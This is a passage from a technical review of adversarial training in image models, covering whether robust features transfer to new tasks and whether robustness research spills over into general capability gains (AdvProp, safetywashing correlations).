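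Starting from a robust model makes it practical to train with a faster attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead of the several small steps of PGD. When a network is trained from scratch with FGSM, it often suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD because it learns to resist only the single step. Zhao and Bagchi did not see this failure when they started from a robust Swin transformer and used the common ℓ∞ bounds of 4/255 and 8/255. FGSM took about a quarter as long as PGD, and its robust accuracy, averaged over several data sets, was only 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255.

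On Caltech-256 at 8/255, fine-tuning fewer weights also improved both clean and robust accuracy. Updating all the weights with FGSM gave 77.87% clean and 50.13% robust accuracy, while freezing the original weights and training only small added layers and the classifier gave 86.92% and 56.86%. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that updating fewer weights preserves more of the pretrained features.

### A case where robustness transfers without adversarial fine-tuning

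In theory, adversarial fine-tuning is not always necessary. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses in-context learning, in which a transformer receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies another example without any change to its weights.

Each task has two normally distributed classes, as in the Gaussian analysis by Ilyas and colleagues, with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. But every task rotates the coordinates at random, so the transformer must work out the rotation from the examples. Under attacks of ℓ2 length up to ρ, with ρ smaller than the length of μ, the best weights in the unrotated coordinates change from Σ⁻¹μ to

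$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=\rho$$

As in the earlier analysis, the added term caps the weight of directions with very little variance.

In an example with two coordinates, let the class means be (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with variances 1 and 0.01. The clean weights are (1, 10), which rely mostly on the low-variance second coordinate. When ρ is about 0.22, τ is 0.25 and the robust weights are about (0.80, 0.38). Clean accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, but accuracy under attack rises from 44% to 79%.

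Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep transformer with linear attention, adversarially pretrained on many such tasks, comes arbitrarily close to the best possible robust accuracy on new ones. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of clean examples. A transformer with standard pretraining does not reach this level even with unlimited data.

Adversarial pretraining can still lower clean accuracy on the new tasks, and robust prediction needs more examples than standard prediction to get equally close to its optimum. Robustness can therefore transfer without any gain in clean accuracy, whereas fine-tuning robust ImageNet networks on clean images often improves clean accuracy without transferring robustness. The proof covers only Gaussian data and a simplified form of attention, so it does not show that a robust vision transformer would behave the same way.

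### Newer encoders

The evidence that robust pretraining improves clean accuracy on new tasks comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels. Many current vision systems instead use transformers, encoders trained without labels, or encoders trained on images with captions, and the existing evidence for these is only indirect.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one, mostly using ResNet-50. All seven were less accurate than the supervised network on ImageNet, but six transferred better with frozen features. MoCoV3, for example, averaged 80.5% accuracy on the new tasks, compared with 74.6% for the supervised network. It also lost a smaller share of its accuracy under attack (51% versus 60%).

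Adversarially trained networks show a similar pattern of lower source accuracy, better transfer and more robustness, but none of these self-supervised encoders was adversarially trained. They differ from the supervised network in their objectives, data augmentation and training length, any of which could improve transfer. The comparison therefore cannot show whether adversarial training would improve a self-supervised encoder's accuracy on new tasks. The encoders' robustness advantage also shrank considerably when Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned them instead of freezing them.

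Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders lose zero-shot accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that the gain is general. But zero-shot accuracy is a different test, because it depends on the match between image and text vectors, which fine-tuning can disturb even if the image features remain useful. Training a new linear classifier on the frozen features would avoid this problem. The gain in clean accuracy is still unconfirmed for CLIP and the other newer encoders, and the ResNet results are not enough to assume it.

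## Why robust features transfer, and when they do not

Robust pretraining raises accuracy a great deal on some new tasks and lowers it on others, so an explanation of why it helps must also predict where it does not. Researchers have proposed four:

| Explanation | What adversarial training does to the features | Tasks that should gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like features | Removes signals that people ignore | Most tasks in which people chose the classes by eye |
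| Shape over texture | Shifts reliance from surface patterns to outlines | Tasks that depend on shape, but not texture tasks |
| Match to coarse images | Removes sensitivity to fine detail | Low-resolution tasks, but not those that depend on fine detail |
| Regularisation | Limits how complex the feature extractor can be | Tasks unlike the source task or with few examples |

The explanations overlap, because many signals that people ignore are fine detail, and so is much of texture. Evidence that fits one explanation often fits another, so the useful experiments are those where their predictions differ.

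### Human-like features and shape

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that a network forced to ignore changes that people also ignore will learn features more like the ones people use. Utrera and colleagues see support for this in their influence-function results, where the robust network relied more on training images of the same class.

Likeness to human vision cannot by itself make features transfer better. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a frozen ResNet-50 adversarially trained with ε = 3 did worse than the standard one on nine of the 12 target data sets, even though people defined the classes in all of them. A network trained to ignore small changes may miss the fine markings that people can use to tell two species of bird apart.

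A more specific explanation is that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Standard ImageNet networks rely more on texture than people do. Utrera and colleagues' robust network did better than the standard one on the repainted images of Stylized ImageNet, which suggests that adversarial training reduces this reliance.

Before fine-tuning, however, the robust network classified only 20.1% of the repainted images correctly. A robust ResNet-50 with the same bound classified 62.83% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, so repainting seems to remove about two thirds of the accuracy. The scores after fine-tuning are harder to interpret because Utrera and colleagues say in one place that fine-tuning updated only the final layer and in another that it updated three blocks. If only the final layer changed, the frozen features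 already contained the information about shape, but if three blocks changed, fine-tuning may have created it. Oddly, the robust network also scored higher on repainted images after fine-tuning (64.2%) than the similar ResNet-50 did on ordinary ones.

Even if robust networks rely more on shape, this may not be why they transfer better, since networks trained on stylised images transferred worse. A network that no longer uses texture should also do especially badly on a texture task. At ε = 3, the frozen ResNet-50 lost 8.6 percentage points on the DTD texture set, which is similar to its loss on pets (8.4) and smaller than its loss on birds (11.3), two other tasks that need fine detail.

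Utrera and colleagues also tested two versions of the Caltech-101 object photographs with damaged textures, fine-tuning three blocks of each network. When they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels, the robust network scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they removed the highest 14% or so of the image frequencies, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. They conclude that robust networks make more use of shape. But both changes remove fine detail of every kind, so the results would be the same if robust features were simply better suited to coarse images.

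### The resolution experiment

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* proposes that the best ε for a task depends on how fine the differences between its classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel, which is 0 in one class and δ in the other. A standard network could learn to separate them however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes up to length ε should be unable to tell them apart if δ is smaller than ε.

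The test images were enlarged to a width of 256 pixels before cropping. This turns each pixel of a CIFAR image into a block of about 64 pixels and multiplies the ℓ2 length of a change to the image by about eight. A bound of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to a bound of about 0.4 on the original.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers shrank every target data set to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and then enlarged it again. This removed the fine detail but kept the classes and the number of examples. They then repeated the frozen-feature experiments. The table compares the standard ResNet-50 with the one trained at ε = 3.

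| Target data set | Original, standard | Original, robust | Shrunk, standard | Shrunk, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 39.32% | 15.87% | 28.59% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 37.10% | 13.85% | 22.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% | 58.01% | 79.50% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 87.43% | 56.55% | 78.86% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 75.42% | 42.73% | 59.79% |
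| Cars | 44.52% | 40.34% | 13.16% | 24.19% |
| DTD | 68.14% | 59.59% | 41.28% | 43.83% |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 86.49% | 66.65% | 78.31% |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 49.30% | 23.62% | 33.90% |

With shrunk images, the robust network was ahead on all 12 data sets. On the ten other than CIFAR, it went from an average of 5.5 points behind to 12.2 points ahead. The best ε for each of those ten was between 0 and 1 with the original images and between 1 and 5 with the shrunk ones, as it was for CIFAR.

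This is the clearest evidence for any of the four explanations, because only the images changed. Both networks were less accurate on small images of pets than on large ones, but the robust network's accuracy fell by only 13.1 points, compared with 36.9 for the standard network. The standard network had learned from sharp photographs, and features that respond to fine detail may become misleading when that detail is missing.

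The experiment also doesn't show that the distance between classes is what matters, because shrinking the images averages neighbouring pixels without moving the classes further apart. It supports the simpler idea that robust features depend less on fine detail. The researchers call resolution a crude proxy for how fine the differences between classes are, and say their evidence is not conclusive.

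The results for texture only partly fit the shape explanation. With frozen features, the texture data set DTD had the smallest gain after shrinking (2.6 points), as the explanation predicts. With full fine-tuning, however, its gain was 3.6 points, well above the average of 1.3 for the ten data sets. The average gain with frozen features was 12.2 points, so a standard network can mostly learn to manage without fine detail if all its weights can change.

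### Robustness away from the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that regularisation, rather than robustness, causes better transfer. Regularisation is anything in training that limits the functions a network can learn, such as a penalty on large weights. In their account, adversarial training helps transfer by limiting the feature extractor, and separately makes the model robust to attack.

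Better robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer. In one counterexample, the source and target tasks have the same inputs but different correct outputs, and all the inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. The loss on either task depends only on the network's outputs on this surface. An attack can move an input off the surface, where the outputs can be arbitrarily bad without affecting either loss, so a network's robustness can be unrelated to how well it transfers.

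In the earlier linear example, where all data lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weights (1, 3) and (1, 0) give the same scores, so they are equally useful for any new task with the same inputs. But an attack of length 0.5 can change the first classifier's predictions and not the second's.

The argument holds only if the target inputs lie on the same surface as the source inputs, but images in a new data set may vary in directions that the source images did not. In the linear example, suppose that the second coordinate of the target inputs varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the label still depends only on the first. The score from the weights (1, 3) is then right about 75% of the time, and the score from (1, 0) is always right. If the new label depends on the second coordinate instead, only the score from (1, 3) helps predict it. So robustness to variation absent from the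 source data can help or hurt transfer, depending on whether that variation is informative about the new label.

### The bound on relative transfer loss

Xu and colleagues use the same setting to show why regularisation might matter. They cap the average size of the learned function f at c, and prove that the relative transfer loss, defined as the target loss minus the source loss, never rises as c falls. The best function under this cap is a scaled-down copy of the correct source output. Reducing c by some amount raises the source loss by exactly that amount and, by the triangle inequality, raises the target loss by no more than that.

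To see what this guarantees, suppose the correct output is always 10 on the source task and always 6 on the target task, and the loss is the absolute error.

| Limit c | Source loss | Target loss | Relative transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

As the limit tightens, the target loss falls and then rises, while the relative loss falls and then stays level. At c = 0, the function has learned nothing, but its relative transfer loss is as low as that of the function that fits the target perfectly. If the correct target output were 12 instead of 6, any limit below 10 would raise the target loss.

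The general theorem covers a feature extractor f, chosen from a set F, and a final layer g, which can be retrained for each task. Let ℓ_S and ℓ_T be the source and target losses, and let g_S be the final layer learned on the source. The relative transfer loss τ and its upper bound are

$$\tau=\inf_g \ell_T(g\circ f)-\ell_S(g_S\circ f)\;\le\; d(F)=\sup_{f'\in F}\Big|\inf_g \ell_S(g\circ f')-\inf_g \ell_T(g\circ f')\Big|$$

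The quantity d(F) is the largest gap between the two tasks for any feature extractor in F, when each task gets its own best final layer. The relative loss of the learned f is at most d(F). This holds because the source layer g_S cannot have a lower loss than the best source layer for f, so the relative loss is at most the gap for f, which is at most d(F) since f is in F. Regularisation that removes functions from F can lower d(F) but cannot raise it.

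Xu and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. If training finds the best source solution and the loss meets certain conditions, some choice of target labels makes the two sides equal. But those labels are chosen to reach the bound, and the loss on a real target task may be far below it, so a smaller bound does not necessarily mean a smaller loss. With limited samples, the bound has extra terms, which also get smaller as F shrinks.

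Rearranging this inequality shows that the target loss is at most the source loss plus d(F). Regularisation reduces d(F) but can increase the source loss, a trade-off that Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

To connect adversarial training to the theorem, they use a result by Roth and colleagues (2020) on networks that are linear within separate regions of the input space. If all perturbations of x up to length ε stay in one region, then

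$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q=\varepsilon\max_{\|v\|_p\le 1}\|J_f(x)\,v\|_q$$

where J_f(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the norm q depends on p. Penalising the largest change under attack is then the same as penalising the Jacobian. Xu and colleagues prove that a stronger penalty of this kind leaves a strictly smaller set of feature extractors, provided that the final layer's weights cannot shrink to zero. The link is exact only while ε stays within a region, though Roth and colleagues observed that it holds approximately over much larger distances. It also applies to a penalty on changes in the output, not to the usual adversarial training loss.

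### When the measure rewards a worse network

Xu and colleagues tested their theory by training ResNet-18 networks with different kinds and strengths of regularisation, then retraining only the last layer for a new task. They transferred from CIFAR-10 to the SVHN house numbers and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. They measured robustness as accuracy on the source task under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.25. Their measure of transfer was relative:

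$$(a_T-a_S)-(a_T^{\text{std}}-a_S^{\text{std}})$$

Here a_T and a_S are the network's target and source accuracies, and "std" marks those of a network with standard training.

Their best-known result comes from controlling the size of the last layer's weights during source training. When these weights are larger, the feature extractor can have smaller outputs. Relative transfer rose with the size of the weights while robustness fell, with a correlation of about −0.9. Penalizing the feature extractor's Jacobian or weights also raised relative transfer, and robustness fell sharply when the penalty was strong.

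The measure can rise while target accuracy falls. Suppose a standard network scores 90% on the source and 60% on the target, and a regularised one scores 80% and 55%. The measure is (55 − 80) − (60 − 90) = +5, although the regularised network is 5 points worse on the target. If both tasks have ten classes, a network that guesses at random scores 10% on each, and its measure is +30.

Subtracting source accuracy also tends to create a negative correlation with robustness. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed accuracy on the same images without an attack, so any change that makes a network much worse on the source lowers robustness and raises the measure. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in robustness under strong penalties to worse performance on the source. For the last-layer experiments, however, they attribute it to the whole network becoming more sensitive, so it is unclear how much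 of the −0.9 correlation comes from the measure.

The last-layer experiments are also an imperfect test of the theorem. If the retrained layer's weights can be any size, larger weights can compensate for smaller features, so limiting feature size alone does not change d(F). Scale could still matter in practice, because the layer was retrained for only 40 epochs with a penalty on large weights.

The target accuracies in the appendix are better evidence. Most of the individual regularisers and augmentations raised target accuracy above that of standard training at some strength, and some did better than adversarial training. In some cases, such as with a strong Jacobian penalty, target accuracy dropped because the network had become too inaccurate on the source.

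These results support the claim that robustness is not necessary for better transfer, since other kinds of regularisation can bring the same benefit. They do not show that robustness hurts target accuracy or that more regularisation always helps. Both target datasets consist of small images, so the results also do not cover the kind of task for which the benefit of robust pretraining is most doubtful.

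### Noise, rotation and blur

Xu and colleagues also use the theory to show that randomly altering the training images acts as regularisation if the alterations are small and leave the image unchanged on average. Gaussian noise meets these conditions, but a fixed rotation or shift does not. In their experiments, relative transfer improved as the noise got stronger, while rotations and shifts had no obvious effect.

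Training with random noise limits a network's sensitivity much less than training with PGD, which may explain why Utrera and colleagues found smaller gains from noise at the same bound. In an image with 150,528 values, a random perturbation typically changes a linear score by only about 1/388 as much as the worst perturbation of the same length.

Two other augmentations fit the resolution explanation better. When Xu and colleagues trained on ImageNet images that they had blurred, or shrunk and enlarged again, relative transfer to CIFAR-10 improved, although robustness fell. The conditions for regularisation do not predict this gain, because blurring does not leave an image unchanged on average. A match between coarse training images and a coarse target does predict it. The improvement is again on the relative measure, but it suggests that a network can gain an advantage on small images without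 adversarial training.

### Linear models and lost information

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a theoretical case for robust pretraining in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*. Xu and colleagues point out that the paper's analysis of adversarial training covers only linear models, and that the proof depends implicitly on regularisation.

A small calculation shows how adversarial training can improve a linear representation. Suppose an input has 100 coordinates, each with variance 1. Four of them have mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the remaining 96 carry no information about the class. With 25 training examples, each estimated mean is off by about 0.2. A classifier that uses these estimates as its weights gives the 96 useless coordinates almost as much total influence as the four useful ones, and classifies about 92% of inputs correctly.

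Now suppose the classifier maximises its average margin under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.4, with the length of its weight vector fixed. Before rescaling, training against this attack shrinks the magnitude of every weight by 0.4, and weights smaller than that become zero. This removes nearly all the useless coordinates, and accuracy rises to about 97%. A new task that depends on the same four coordinates would start from a less noisy representation. But if the new task depends on a coordinate whose mean was only 0.3 on the source task, adversarial training will usually have removed that coordinate.

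In this calculation, adversarial training also improves source accuracy because there are so few examples. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same effect on small training sets. But robust training lowers accuracy on ImageNet, which is large, so reducing this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation there.

*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) explains transfer by a loss of information. The paper uses Fisher information, which depends on how much the representation responds to small changes in the input. A Jacobian penalty limits a similar quantity. In the linear example with two inputs, the squared sensitivity is 10 for the weights (1, 3) and 1 for (1, 0).

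Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found that features with less Fisher information are easier to turn back into images. This is possible because Fisher information measures how strongly features respond to tiny changes in the input, not how much of the image can be recovered from them. A representation can be insensitive to faint pixel patterns and still record the visible content well.

Removing information from a representation can help when the new classifier is linear or has few training examples. It does not help a classifier that has unlimited data and can compute any function of the features, because such a classifier could ignore whatever is useless. This is consistent with robust features giving larger gains when they are frozen and when the training set is small.

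### Which tasks should gain

The evidence best supports the idea that adversarial training makes features less dependent on faint, fine detail. If so, low-resolution tasks should gain most when the network is frozen, and less when all its weights can change or target data is plentiful. The results for CIFAR and the shrunk photographs follow this pattern.

Factors other than resolution also affect transfer. In the experiments by Utrera and colleagues, digit and character datasets gained more from robust features than CIFAR did, though all these images are small. Digits and characters consist of strokes and look less like ImageNet photographs than CIFAR images do, so shape or distance from the source task may also matter.

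A small training set does not seem to make up for the detail missing from robust features, at least at ε = 3. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, the frozen ResNet-50 with this ε lost between 4.8 and 8.6 points on the flower, pet and texture sets, which each had fewer than 4,000 training images. Utrera and colleagues tested training sets of only a few hundred images, where regularisation should matter more, but they did not use high-resolution photographs.

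Tasks with high-resolution images and classes that differ in small markings should lose accuracy under strong robust pretraining, as the bird and pet datasets did. Aircraft was the main exception, gaining 2.1 points at ε = 3 and 4.6 at ε = 1. Aircraft types may differ more in outline than bird species do, which would fit the shape explanation, but no experiment has tested this. For most photographs, a very small ε is safer and should raise or lower accuracy only slightly.

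## What the evidence says about capability spillover

Capability spillover is a gain in general performance that comes from research aimed at safety or security. A company that wants better image classifiers will welcome any accuracy gained from robust pretraining, but an AI safety researcher may have mixed feelings. Safety researchers study robustness to make AI systems harder to fool. If their methods also make those systems more capable in general, their work speeds up the development of the technology whose risks they hope to reduce.

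### The argument about side effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), written for researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from future AI, argues that general capability has mixed effects on safety. A more capable model avoids some mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. A method that raises both a safety metric and general capability therefore has an unclear overall effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the increase in capability a capabilities externality and advise safety researchers to keep it small.

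In practice, they ask researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and how much it changes a correlate of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy. The aim is to improve the balance between the two. One of their cautionary examples is training language models on people's preferences between answers, which partly rewards capability because people prefer answers from more capable models. Improving capability can also improve safety metrics. For example, pretraining makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness.

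Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections. Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without such systems, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. Others say that a well-intentioned developer should race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think the same resources might reduce risk more if used for safety research. The third objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads to earlier deployment. They accept this as a future danger, but note that many companies had no credible safety effort.

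Hendrycks and Mazeika list adversarial robustness as a safety problem because one AI system may in future optimise a score that another assigns. For example, one model might rate actions by how well they fit human values while a second system searches for actions with high ratings. If the first model has weaknesses like those of image classifiers, the search may find actions that rate well but nobody wants. This threat is broader than the one in adversarial training, because nothing limits the search to changes smaller than some ε. Hendrycks and Mazeika give robustness their highest rating for importance but their lowest for neglectedness.

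*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a later paper whose co-authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, collects arguments about whether robustness is a separate goal from capability. One argument for separating them is that robustness concerns rare worst cases. A person who can withstand more poisons is not more intelligent, and a program that survives malformed input is not generally faster or easier to use. The opposing argument is that a more robust model must have better representations and so generalise to harder cases, which is a large part of what capability means. Ren and colleagues call the arguments on both sides dubious and want measurements instead.

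The research on robust features seems to support the argument about better representations, but it bears on three different claims:

- Robust models have useful properties that standard models lack.
- Adversarial training improves general performance more than other uses of the same computation.
- Developers use adversarial training to make their models better in general.

There is good evidence that robust representations have useful properties, though most of these are narrow. Robust features transfer much better to low-resolution images, and their gradients can be used to generate and edit pictures. Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed test could easily miss such gains. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, so by that measure its capabilities externality is negative, even when the same network becomes far more accurate on CIFAR. But a useful property adds little to general capability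 if another method provides the same benefit with less computation, so the comparison at equal computation is important.

### Adversarial examples for average accuracy

AdvProp, a method developed at Google and Johns Hopkins University, is the clearest case of a developer using adversarial examples to improve general performance. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which treats adversarial examples as extra training data that prevents overfitting.

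The method depends on batch normalisation, which rescales activations using batch statistics. Clean and attacked images produce activations with different statistics, so statistics computed over both together match neither. Suppose an activation averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An equal mixture has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. After shared normalisation, the activation averages −0.71 on clean images and +0.71 on attacked ones, and later layers have to process both distributions.

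AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, while all other weights are shared. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Pass the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the attacked images through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The objective is therefore

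$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L_{\text{main}}(\theta,x,y)+L_{\text{aux}}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

where δ is the perturbation from the attack. After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the network classifies every image with the main ones.

AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier at the time, by 0.7 percentage points. The gains were larger on harder versions of the task: 6.5 points on ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and other corruptions), 7.0 on ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers find difficult) and 4.8 on Stylized ImageNet. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet, the best result at the time without extra data. It also beat a network with 9.4 times as many parameters that was trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, but the two networks differed in too many ways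 for that comparison to isolate the effect of AdvProp.

Improving average accuracy is a different goal from worst-case robustness, as the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also points out. In AdvProp, the main normalisation layers never process attacked images during training, so the final network is not directly trained to resist attacks. AdvProp improves average accuracy on corrupted and unusual images, but it does not guarantee accuracy under the worst perturbation within a bound.

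AdvProp has a clear capabilities externality by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standards, because it improves accuracy on both ordinary and difficult images. It also shows that a technique from security research can improve general performance. But the technique does so only in a modified form that no longer aims for worst-case robustness, so AdvProp is weak evidence that such robustness makes models more capable.

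### The same computation spent in other ways

With K attack steps per image, AdvProp needs K + 2 times as much computation per pass through the data as standard training. Training on the clean images takes one unit, generating the attacks takes K, and training on the attacked images takes one more. At the default of five steps, the total is seven times as much.

In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether the gain remains when the method uses the same amount of computation as standard training, which took 105 passes through ImageNet. To match that amount, they reduced the method's number of passes. They also designed a version that needs less computation. The last row below shows a larger network from the same paper, trained the standard way. Its computation is a rough estimate based on its number of layers. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sketches and other renditions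 of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-C scores measure error, so lower is better.

| Network and training | Computation | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp, 5 attack steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 | 42.3% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp, 5 steps, 15 passes | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 | 31.7% | 8.6% |
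| ResNet-50, AdvProp, 1 attack step | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3 | 39.5% | 8.6% |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp, 1 step, 35 passes | 1× | 73.9% | 59.6 | 36.5% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-50, Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 | 38.2% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-152, standard | about 3× | 78.3% | 52.3 | 40.5% | 10.5% |

At equal computation, ImageNet accuracy is 9.4 points lower with the original method than with standard training, because 15 passes over the clean images are too few for the network to learn well. With the one-attack-step version, accuracy is 2.3 points lower than with standard training.

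Fast AdvProp avoids most of the extra computation by attacking only 20% of the images in each batch, with a single step. It also reuses the attack's backward pass to update the weights. Each epoch still takes 1.2 times as much computation as in standard training, so Mei and colleagues cut the number of epochs from 105 to 87 to compensate.

The result is 0.3 points more accurate on ImageNet than standard training, or about 150 of the 50,000 test images. ResNet-101 showed no difference, and ResNet-152 again gained 0.3 points. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so the gain in ordinary accuracy could be mostly noise. The improvements on ImageNet-C, of 2.1 to 3.0 points, are more convincing because they are larger and appear for all three networks.

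Even this small gain required careful tuning. Reusing the backward pass at first inflated training accuracy on attacked images, because batch normalization leaked information between the images in a batch. That accuracy reached 88.0%, compared with 73.3% on clean images, which should have been easier. Mei and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the attacked images between processors. They also had to adjust the relative weight of clean and attacked images and how fast different layers learned. Without these last two adjustments, accuracy was 76.2%, the same as with standard training.

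More adversarial examples did not help either. When Mei and colleagues attacked half of the images instead of a fifth, and made fewer passes to keep total computation constant, accuracy fell to 75.4%. When total computation is fixed, each attack leaves less of it for learning on clean images.

The table has no standard ResNet-50 trained for seven times as long, so it does not show what the same architecture would gain from the extra computation. However, the ResNet-152 result gives some idea of how else a developer could use that computation. This larger network takes about as much computation to train as a ResNet-50 with one-step AdvProp, and it did better on all four tests. It also beat the five-step version on ordinary accuracy with less than half the training computation, though it was slightly worse on the other three tests. The larger network is slower to use after training, which matters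 to a developer who has to run the model many times.

Mixup, a regulariser that needs less computation than AdvProp, is also competitive with it. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, with no attack. Mei and colleagues ran it for 180 passes, or about 1.7 times the standard computation. The resulting network had an ImageNet-C error of 53.4 and accuracies of 41.0% on ImageNet-R and 10.0% on Stylized ImageNet. It did better on all three than one-step AdvProp, which used three times the standard computation. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, did worse than standard training on the same tests. Adding Fast AdvProp improved these results for both methods and left ordinary ImageNet accuracy about the same. Adversarial examples therefore seem to provide a benefit that Mixup does not, but mainly on unusual images.

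These experiments concern AdvProp. None of the transfer studies of worst-case adversarial training gives the standard network the extra computation that its robust counterpart uses, whether for longer training, a larger architecture or more data. Xu and colleagues did compare adversarial training with regularisers that need less computation, and some of these gave higher target accuracy. This is evidence against adversarial training being the best use of computation, at least for the small target images they used.

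Whether robust pretraining is worthwhile also depends on who trains the network. Someone who downloads a published robust network can benefit from it on a small, low-resolution data set, even if the benefits didn't justify the compute the developer used to train it.

### Adoption after AdvProp

AdvProp led to much further research. Mei and colleagues cite extensions to object detection, contrastive learning (which trains encoders to give two views of the same image similar representations) and training with very large batches. They also cite work from 2021 that uses a form of adversarial training to improve vision transformers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also describes methods that use adversarial examples to improve semi-supervised learning and performance on tasks that combine images and text, such as answering questions about a picture.

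The gains do not always carry over to a new task. In Mei and colleagues' own detection experiment on COCO, Fast AdvProp and standard training had the same average precision on clean images (35.8%). On corrupted images, Fast AdvProp scored 19.0% and standard training scored 17.6%.

Developers of large encoders might also avoid AdvProp for practical reasons. Mei and colleagues say that the computation it requires has limited its use with larger networks and data sets. Many newer architectures, including vision transformers, use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image. Clean and attacked images therefore don't share an average and variance, which removes part of the original reason for AdvProp. Developers could still use separate rescaling parameters for the two kinds of image, and Mei and colleagues cite work suggesting that these matter more than separate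 statistics.

This record shows that researchers, including some at Google, adopted adversarial training for general performance, mostly between 2019 and 2022, but not that the developers of today's leading vision encoders use it for that purpose. Robust versions of encoders such as CLIP don't show this either, because researchers made them robust by fine-tuning the finished encoders, and zero-shot accuracy fell.

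### What correlations across models can show

Ren and colleagues test whether models that are more capable in general also score higher on safety benchmarks. If so, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

They first built a capability score for language models from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After standardising the results, they used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation. The capability score of a model is its position along it:

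$$\text{capability score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

B is the table of standardised results, with one row per model, and PC₁ contains the weights. Ren and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation is 100% if both rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are reversed. They regard correlations below 40% as low. For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy alone as the capability score.

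| Robustness benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions about text that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with altered words or sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same kind of task with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts by people trying to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another language model writes | −42.8% |
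| GCG | Harmful requests with an optimised string of text added | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 | −41.8% |

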